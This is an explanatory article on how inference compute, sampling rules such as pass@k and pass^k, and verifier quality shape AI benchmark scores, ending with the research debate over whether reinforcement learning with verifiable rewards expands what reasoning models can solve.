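# Reporting inference compute alongside AI benchmark scores

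## Why a benchmark score depends on how much was spent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, and they usually publish the result as one number, such as the percentage of mathematics problems a model solved. That number depends partly on how much computation the tester allowed for each task. A model that is allowed to work longer on a problem, or to try it more times, will usually score higher.

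The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, at five settings. On the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, the model scored 43 at the lowest setting, 57 at the highest, and 52, 55 and 55 at the settings in between. The average cost per task was $1.42 at the lowest setting and $6.24 at the highest, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page. Someone who sees only the 57 cannot tell that the same model scored 43 when less was spent on each task.

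### Tokens, training and inference

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are roughly short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers bill by the token. Training compute is the computation used to build a model. Inference compute, also known as test-time compute, is the computation used to run the finished model, and it grows with the number of tokens the model reads and writes. The essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, compares the two to ways of getting better work from employees, with training compute like more years of training and inference compute like more time for each task.

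Research on scaling laws, the regular relations between computation and performance, traditionally dealt with training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes more recent work that moves part of the computation to inference, which sometimes lets a small model outperform a larger one on hard reasoning tasks. According to the paper, these gains are not guaranteed and depend on the task and on the method for searching through answers and checking them.

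Chance enters at every token. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. A setting called temperature widens or narrows the draw. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the likeliest tokens and a high one gives the unlikely ones more of a chance. Two runs on the same question can part ways early and end in different answers. (This can happen even at temperature zero, as Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, point out.)

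Because of this randomness, repeated attempts can help. If a model answers a certain question correctly one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one correct answer about 65% of the time. A person or program still has to identify a correct answer among the ten.

### Serial and parallel spending

An attempt is one independent run of a model on one task, from start to final answer. A tester can use more compute by making a single attempt longer (serial spending) or by running more attempts (parallel spending). "Parallel" here means independent, so the attempts can run one after another as long as none builds on an earlier one.

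The simplest serial method is longer reasoning. Current models can write out intermediate working, in what are called reasoning tokens, before they answer. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a "thinking budget", a limit on these tokens that developers could set. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy on mathematics questions rose logarithmically with the number of reasoning tokens, although the model generally stopped before using its whole budget.

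Other providers offer effort settings instead of a ceiling. OpenAI's current developer documentation lists settings from "none" to "max", though a given model may not support every setting. It also lists a separate "pro" mode, in which the model does more work and uses more tokens. A response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the customer cannot read but which OpenAI bills as output. Two answers of the same visible length can therefore differ greatly in cost.

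Agents cost much more to run. An agent is a model that works towards a goal in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser and taking in the result of each step before the next. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. Kapoor and colleagues report that the developers of SWE-Agent, a programming agent, capped each run at $4, enough in 2024 for hundreds of thousands of tokens.

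A scaffold can change how much is spent even when the model and its effort setting stay the same. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares several scaffolds for OpenAI's Codex agent, one of which prompts the agent to stop and report when it meets a difficulty. That scaffold used more tokens than the plain one in every comparison. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles, the scaffolds that cost more also scored higher. The extra inference plausibly raised the scores, but solving more levels could also have raised the cost, since an agent that solves one level goes on to the next and uses more tokens there.

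A model's effort setting is a poor substitute for a measurement of what the run cost. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the cost of testing the model at each setting. With the standard scaffold, the model scored 17.5% at low effort for $38,166 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. With a second scaffold, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 98.0% at low effort for $21,298. The highest score therefore need not come from the most expensive run, and a cost figure explains little without a description of the scaffold.

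Retries can use more compute either by lengthening an attempt or by adding another. In programming tasks, the scaffold can run the code against tests that come with the problem. If the code fails and the model reads the error and repairs its program, the same attempt gets longer. If the scaffold discards the program and asks for a new one, that is another attempt.

Where no such test exists, a tester can still run many attempts and choose among the answers. In a majority vote, the system submits the most common answer. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the system submits the one that a verifier ranks highest. A verifier is anything that judges answers without access to the official grade. Anthropic used a learned scoring model as the verifier when it reported 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. That score took the equivalent of 256 independent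 samples per question, each with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. Anthropic said that the newly released model did not offer parallel sampling, so a customer who paid for one answer did not get the system that scored 84.8%.

Teams of agents use both parallel and serial compute. Several agents may work on parts of a task at the same time, or check one another's results, and each agent uses a lot of serial compute.

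### How large the effect can be: AlphaCode

AlphaCode, a 2022 DeepMind system, wrote programs to solve competition problems. Kapoor and colleagues report that its accuracy rose from close to 0% with one try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Few later systems have shown this effect over so wide a range. A problem counted as solved if any of up to ten submitted answers was correct, so the percentages for the larger budgets are not the chance that a single answer was right.

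*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system whose model wrote up to a million separate programs for each problem, with almost no revision, so "retries" is a loose word for what it did. The system ran all the programs on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. It then grouped the remaining programs that behaved alike on further inputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest, up to the limit of ten. Hidden tests determined whether any of the ten was correct.

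The following results are for the largest model, on 117 validation problems.

| Programs written per problem | Solved without clustering | Solved with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

The extra programs helped only because the system filtered them. When Li and colleagues skipped the filtering and picked ten programs at random, the solve rate stayed flat no matter how many programs the model had written.

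### Reading a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary chart of these results, the first three budgets would crowd into the leftmost tenth of the picture. Researchers therefore usually plot inference compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples: the step from 1,000 to 10,000 is as wide as the step from 100,000 to 1,000,000. Scores plotted this way often fall close to a straight line, which has the form

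score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of points gained each time the compute grows tenfold. To gain g more points, a tester must multiply the compute by 10^(g/b). Each equal gain therefore costs a constant multiple more, and the sums involved grow quickly.

With clustering, AlphaCode gained 13.2 points over three tenfold increases in the number of programs per problem, an average of 4.4 points per increase. At that rate, each additional point required about 1.7 times as many programs as the point before. The first increase added 5.2 points with 9,000 extra programs per problem, while the last added 2.4 points with 900,000. That last gain is smaller than a straight line on a logarithmic scale would give. Li and colleagues also found that the curve bends down slightly at the largest budgets.

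Longer reasoning can follow the same pattern at a much smaller scale. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-32B, an openly available reasoning model, on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 37.8% with 2,000 tokens per problem, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. The first doubling added 8.7 points and the second added 7.3, a difference of less than one problem, although the second used twice as many extra tokens. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) found that, with repeated sampling, the share of problems solved by at least one sample often follows the same pattern over a ten-thousandfold range in the number of samples.

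A line like this cannot keep rising forever, because a score cannot exceed 100%. Over a wide enough range the curve is a stretched S, and Forethought places the part that looks straight at roughly 20% to 80%. Forethought also warns that the axis makes progress look healthier than it is, because the cost of each further step rises exponentially even when the line climbs steadily.

If one system's curve on this axis is another's shifted to the left, the first system reaches each score with a fixed fraction of the compute the second needs. A steeper curve is a greater improvement than a shift, because the fraction of compute saved grows with the target score. In the AlphaCode results, the larger models had steeper curves. If one system's curve levels off at a higher score, that system solves problems the other does not solve with any amount of compute on the chart.

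### Two opposite errors

Hidden spending, meaning inference compute that raised a score but was not reported with it, can make one system look better than another. If a developer publishes a score from 256 samples per question beside a rival's score from one, readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether the difference comes from the model, the sampling or both. Systems with equal scores can also differ in cost. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 points on an earlier version of its index, but cost $3.26 and $7.63 per task, respectively.

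Readers can mistake higher spending for greater ability even when they can see the costs. OpenAI's o3 model scored up to 88% on an earlier puzzle test, ARC-AGI, a few months after its predecessor o1 had reached 32%. Many people took this for a leap in ability. Forethought pointed out that the published chart never showed the two models at the same cost, and that its logarithmic axis made the gap in compute look modest. The high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test. Forethought thought that o3 probably did perform better for the same money, but that the chart was weak evidence of this.

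The opposite error is to set too small a budget, which makes a system look weaker than it is. OpenAI warns developers that a response can hit its token limit while the model is still reasoning and return no visible answer, which a benchmark would mark as a failure. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through a repair fails in the same way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares such testing to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and could miss one if its budget is too small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats any score taken while scores are still rising with compute as a lower bound on what the model can do.

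Testing every system with the same small compute budget makes the comparison equal, but it may stop all of them before they can solve the harder tasks. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a small budget also lowers newer models' scores more.

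## Choosing what counts as success

A tester who runs a model several times on each task has to decide how to count the attempts. If a model solves a task in two of five attempts, the tester can record a success (at least one attempt worked), a failure (not all of them did) or 40%. Researchers use all of these rules, and the same attempts can give scores that differ by tens of points.

Benchmarks that award partial credit also need a pass mark for each attempt. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, sets it at 0.75. Its developers ranked models by the share of tasks they passed on all three attempts, then repeated the ranking with other pass marks. The order stayed close to the original at 0.70 and 0.80, where the Kendall correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.89 (1 means the same order). At 0.90, the correlation was 0.74.

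### Five rules and the uses they fit

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent.

Pass@1 is p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It fits any use that doesn't allow a second try. In *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) point out that a customer service agent has only one chance to serve the user.

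Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. It suits tasks where a reliable check can pick out the success and failed attempts waste only compute, such as searching for a mathematical proof that a program can verify.

Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed, or p^k. It fits a service that must not fail.

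Majority voting doesn't require checking whether each answer is correct, but the answers have to be easy to compare. Numbers are easy to compare, but programs are harder because two correct ones rarely match line for line.

Best-of-n fits uses where the system can rank its answers but cannot confirm which are right. The score equals pass@n if a perfect verifier picks the answer and pass@1 if the answer is picked at random.

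The table gives the results of five attempts for a model that succeeds 30% of the time and for one that succeeds 60% of the time.

| Rule | Success means | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | a single attempt is right | 30% | 60% |
| pass@5 | at least one of five is right | 83% | 99% |
| pass^5 | all five are right | 0.2% | 8% |
| Majority vote of five | the most common answer is right | 16% | 68% |
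| Best of five | the verifier's choice is right | depends on the verifier | depends on the verifier |

The figures for the vote apply when all wrong answers agree, so the correct answer needs three votes out of five. If every wrong answer is different, two votes are enough, and the vote at p = 0.3 succeeds 54% of the time (with ties broken at random). As the number of votes grows, the result settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Voting therefore helps on tasks where that answer is right and hurts on the others.

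### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

A tester does not know p, and has to estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c succeeded. Running exactly k attempts and noting whether any succeeded gives a result that varies a lot from one experiment to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, instead ran 200 attempts per task for values of k up to 100. For each task they calculated

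pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and then averaged over the tasks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

If the tester had made only k attempts, they could have been any k of the n recorded ones, so there are C(n, k) possible sets. A set contains no success only if all k attempts come from the n − c failures, which is true of C(n − c, k) sets. The ratio C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is therefore the share of sets without a success, and one minus that ratio is the share with at least one.

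The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. Each set has k independent attempts, so the probability that it contains no success is (1 − p)^k. Overlap between sets does not change the average, so the expected share of sets without a success is also (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues prove the same result by summing over every possible value of c.

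Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and the tester wants pass@5. There are 252 sets of five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. (With hundreds of attempts these counts become unwieldy, so Chen and colleagues provide a script that works out the ratio term by term.)

The plug-in formula replaces p with the observed success rate, c/n, and gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, or 83.2%. It is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the ten with replacement, so the same failure can come up twice and take the place of a success.

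The plug-in formula underestimates pass@k on average because pass@k rises more and more slowly as p grows. If the true p is 0.3, estimating it as 0.4 raises the pass@5 estimate by 9 points, while estimating it as 0.2 lowers it by 16, so the errors do not cancel. With ten attempts per task, the plug-in estimate averages 76.0% when the true value is 83.2%.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong for a single task. If p is exactly 0.3, the true pass@5 is 83.2%, so the 91.7% estimated from three successes is too high. Two successes would have given 77.8%, and one would have given 50%. Over many tasks, these errors balance out.

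The same counting gives C(c, k) / C(n, k) as an unbiased estimate of pass^k. The plug-in version, (c/n)^k, overestimates pass^k on average. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless defines pass^k as (c/n)^k, so two reports can give different figures for the same attempts.

Both formulas are unreliable when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulation, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, and the plug-in estimate is 16.8%. With nine successes the unbiased estimate would have been 20%, and with seven it would have been zero. Estimating pass^8 reliably takes many more than ten attempts per task.

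### Equal averages, different tasks

A model could have a pass@1 of 50% on two benchmarks for different reasons. On the first, it has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so its pass@5 is 96.9% and its pass^5 is 3.1%. On the second, it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, so both pass@5 and pass^5 are 50%.

A tester therefore has to estimate pass@k for each task before averaging. Putting the benchmark's average success rate into the formula makes pass@k too high and pass^k too low, and the error can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each programming agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which ask an agent to fix reported problems in real software. The table compares two of their results with the values calculated from the pass@1 score as if every task were equally hard.

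| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5, measured | pass@5, if tasks were equally hard | pass^5, measured | pass^5, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Both agents nearly always solve some tasks and nearly always fail others. Retries therefore solve far fewer additional tasks than one would expect from the average success rate, and an agent that solves a task once is more likely to solve it again than that average implies.

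The mix of tasks also determines how much a tester gains from repeating them. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat a benchmark's M tasks as a random sample from a larger population and run each one N times. The variance of the average pass rate is then

(variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

Only the term for chance within a task shrinks as N grows. On the uniform benchmark above, with 100 tasks, going from one attempt per task to ten reduces the standard error (the typical size of the error) from 5 points to 1.6. On the divided benchmark, it stays at 5 points however many attempts the tester makes, and only adding tasks would reduce it. These standard errors apply when the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks in general. For the score on those 100 tasks alone, repeated attempts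 can make the error as small as the tester likes.

### Pass@k without a verifier

A user benefits from a high pass@k score only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe the metric as the score of an oracle that knows the tests in advance. They also tested selection without an oracle on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex-S, a version of their model, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the sample whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average, the score rose from 37.7% to 44.5%, about a sixth of the possible gain.

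The best temperature also depends on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied attempts help when only one of the 100 has to succeed. If a developer tunes the temperature separately for each score, no single setting achieves both.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how wide the gap between generating a correct answer and choosing one can become. They sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem in mathematics and programming. Coverage, their term for the share of problems that at least one sample solved, kept rising as the number of samples grew. On 128 competition questions from MATH, the coverage of the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000.

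Brown and colleagues then tried choosing one answer per problem without seeing the official solution, using majority voting, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) or a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range of samples, the largest improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%. According to the abstract, improvement levels off at several hundred samples; according to the main text, it does so at about 100. Voting levels off because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples never becomes the most common one.

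On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repair tasks, making 250 attempts per problem instead of one raised the share of solved problems from 15.9% to 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. However, the same tests were used to pick the winning attempt and to grade it. The 56% is therefore a pass@250 score, and a developer fixing a new bug without such tests could not count on the same success rate.

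Even the official tests were imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same code. They also checked the tests for 122 problems in CodeContests, a set of competition problems, against solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of those problems, the tests rejected at least one such solution. When a test can fail a correct program at random, part of the gain from more attempts comes from giving correct programs more chances to pass.

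### Imperfect verifiers

The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong answer, limits what retries can achieve. Suppose an attempt is correct 30% of the time, and is wrong but passes the available tests another 10%. Three quarters of passing attempts are then correct, so a system that retries until one passes will be right 75% of the time on this task, however large its budget. If it stops after five attempts, it returns a correct answer 69% of the time, a wrong one 23% and nothing 8%, even though pass@5 is 83%.

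Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect by using HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge correctness. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. For several of these models, even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

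Stroebl and colleagues also included a penalty for wrong answers. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computation. Models solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for wrong programs was large enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

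These experiments used short programming problems and human-written tests. The right penalty for an error also depends on the use. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. A proof checker avoids it because it accepts only valid proofs.

The levelling-off in *Large Language Monkeys* is less general because it depends on how good the judge is. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions that had reached the correct answer on school mathematics problems and found sound reasoning in over 90%, so a better judge would have had sound reasoning to recognise. In 2025, Anthropic used a scoring model to choose among 256 samples on GPQA, well past the 100 or so at which the 2024 methods stopped improving, but the resulting score does not show how much the samples beyond that point added.

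### Measuring reliability

Much of the work from 2026 concerns whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this, as the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. In their benchmark, τ-bench, an agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks up and changes records, and must follow a written company policy. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state and the agent has given the customer the necessary information. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

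Pass^8 repeats the same task eight times. A company is less likely to succeed with all eight of its customers if each brings a different request. If the requests are drawn at random from tasks like these, the chance of serving all eight correctly is 0.61^8, or about 2%.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, found a similar gap on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. Some of the failures came from vague instructions. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the grading program would check, pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing the randomness in the choice of tokens helped less consistently, raising pass^3 for two smaller models and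 lowering it for another.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They measured consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the model's chance of solving a task, estimated from the five runs. A task scores 1 if the model always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the model solves it half the time. Consistency stayed low for all the models. Overall reliability, which also covers factors such as sensitivity to rewording, improved only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose much more.

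Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. If a task's answer key is wrong, a capable agent can appear to fail the task consistently.

How consistently current agents succeed varies widely by type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, with three attempts per task. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, meaning none of the 11 solved any task on all three attempts.

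METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that raising a success rate from 95% to 100% may be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. One way to show this is to count "nines of reliability", −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This gives 1 for 90%, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%.

The choice of rule can also change which model comes first. In the baseline results for CAR-bench, an agent benchmark, GPT-5.2 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on pass@1 (0.68 to 0.67) but lower on pass^3 (0.53 to 0.58). The one-point lead on pass@1 is weak evidence. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between identical runs of the same agent, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

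Rankings by pass@k take even longer to stabilise. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran 11 models 80 times on four mathematics competitions to see how many trials a stable ranking took. On one competition, ranking by average accuracy took about 27 trials and ranking by pass@k about 49. On two others, the pass@k ranking often failed to stabilise. The comparison somewhat favours average accuracy, because the study treated the ranking by average accuracy after 80 trials as correct, and pass@k can legitimately rank models differently. But a tester with only a few attempts per task can estimate pass@1 much better than pass@k. If the intended use calls for pass@k or pass^k, the tester should fix the rule and the value of k before seeing results, and plan for several times k attempts on each task.

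## What success in many attempts shows about a model

Researchers also use pass@k with k in the hundreds to find which problems a model can solve at all. In 2025 this use led to a dispute over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training reasoning models. In this training, a model attempts problems, a program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely, which usually raises pass@1. The dispute is about whether the trained model can solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only succeeds more often on problems it could already solve occasionally.

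### Base models catch up at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before such training ("base models") and after it. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school problems to competition problems. They also ran tests on programming and on mathematics questions with images. Each attempt could use up to 16,384 tokens, and the largest k on the mathematics benchmarks was 128 or 1,024.

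The trained models were ahead with one attempt per question (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues concluded that training made existing solutions more likely but added no new ones. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned high probability to solutions written by the trained model, although this check covered only two problems.

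They acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution. Their argument therefore depends on the base models succeeding within a number of attempts that a laboratory can run, such as 128 or 1,024.

The gap between the base and trained models at large k was sometimes tiny. In a controlled comparison, Yue and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model with six algorithms and tested it on 821 new competition problems. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% and lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 68.3%. Three of the other five algorithms raised pass@256 slightly above the base model's. With three times as much GRPO training, pass@1 reached 28.3% and pass@256 fell to 63.9%. The evidence that training makes a model lose problems it could previously solve is therefore much stronger for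 long training than for short.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but the base model scores higher when each model gets seven or more attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

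The training algorithm gives some reason to expect this. GRPO makes a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the problem has no effect on the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the losses in "boundary" problems, which the base model solves rarely but often enough for repeated attempts to help.

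*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model of the training in which problems share a set of solution strategies. It proves that once those strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If success rates fall on the hardest problems, the two pass@k curves must cross.

### Results that point the other way

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 92,000 problems from six areas. On AIME, the smaller base model overtook its trained version at k = 64, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The larger base model never overtook its trained version in the range tested. Size alone probably does not explain this, because Yue and colleagues had seen the base model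 overtake a different trained 32-billion-parameter model on AIME. The two studies also used different training data and sampling settings.

Cheng and colleagues found a clearer gain on Zebra Puzzle, a logic puzzle solved by combining many clues about who has what. Both trained models solved puzzles that their base models did not. The smaller model's curve flattened at about k = 32, while the larger one's kept rising. The researchers suspect that such puzzles are rare in base models' training text, which would leave more for reinforcement learning to add. The reinforcement learning data included puzzles of the same type, but the researchers generated new ones for the test.

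Sampling settings also affect the results. Cheng and colleagues found that a higher temperature improved the trained model's score at large k, and they advise caution in reading pass@k as the limit of a model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues had raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. This improved its score slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

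In programming, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that a trained 7-billion-parameter model scored about 10 points higher than its starting model at every k from 1 to 1,024 on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent competition problems. The starting model had already learned from solutions written by a stronger model, which is called distillation. Yue and colleagues found that distillation can raise the whole pass@k curve, and a model with more good solutions to draw on may gain more from later training. But they also tested a distilled programming model and reported the same trend as in mathematics, so the use of a distilled starting model does not settle the disagreement.

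An agent's chance of success depends on how much it can use tools in each attempt, as well as on the number of attempts. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help unless it guesses or already knows the answer. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines PASS@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use.

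Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions, with a tool that searched ten paragraphs per question. They then compared it with the base agent on 100 new two-step questions, making 64 attempts at each with a limit of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 searches. With up to five searches, the base agent led by 36.3% to 33.5% on a single attempt. The two were level at about four attempts, and at 64 the trained agent led by 81% to 77%. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Both agents stopped improving beyond two searches, so the trained agent's advantage came from making better use of two searches rather than from benefiting from more.

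The trained agent's lead rests on very few questions. It solved five that the base agent did not, and failed one that the base agent solved. If each of those six had been equally likely to favor either agent, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that the training did not cover, the trained agent gained three and lost three, so some results change even without relevant training.

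A comparison with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, gives firmer evidence. Zhai and colleagues used the same 200 training questions for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On the two-step test questions, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that the supervised agent missed, and missed only one that the supervised agent solved.

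Zhai and colleagues say that training gave the agent new capabilities, but they attribute the gain to a shift of probability towards strategies the base agent already had. These two descriptions are compatible only if "could not solve" means "did not solve in 64 attempts". An agent that solves a question 4% of the time has a 7% chance of failing 64 times in a row. More generally, with 95% confidence, n failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 3/n, which is about 5% for 64 attempts and 0.3% for 1,024.

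The same applies to the 23 extra LiveCodeBench v6 problems that *AceReason-Nemotron* counts as newly solvable because the starting model failed them 64 times.

### Guesses and faulty reasoning

A success may also say little about ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who picks one at random is right one time in 1,000. The chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is

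1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%

At that rate, uniform guessing would solve about 19 of 30 problems, as many as the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved in the experiment by Yue and colleagues. At k = 64, where the curves crossed for Cheng and colleagues, the chance of solving a problem this way is only 6%, so uniform guessing explains much less there. But models do not guess uniformly, and a model that can narrow the range of plausible answers will guess correctly more often.

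Other tests are even easier to guess. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers among them. The model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, as a random guesser almost certainly would.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the trained model's lead on AIME 2025 fell from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128, and attributes this to AIME's small range of possible answers. On LiveCodeBench v6, the lead was still 5 points at k = 128. A ceiling effect could also shrink the lead, since two models that solve nearly every problem must have similar scores.

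Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME, the researchers first removed the problems that the base model could occasionally answer without written reasoning, which left 18 of 30. Of the hardest remaining problems, the base model had sound solutions for five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore does not explain most of the base models' successes on these problems, though the AIME check is small.

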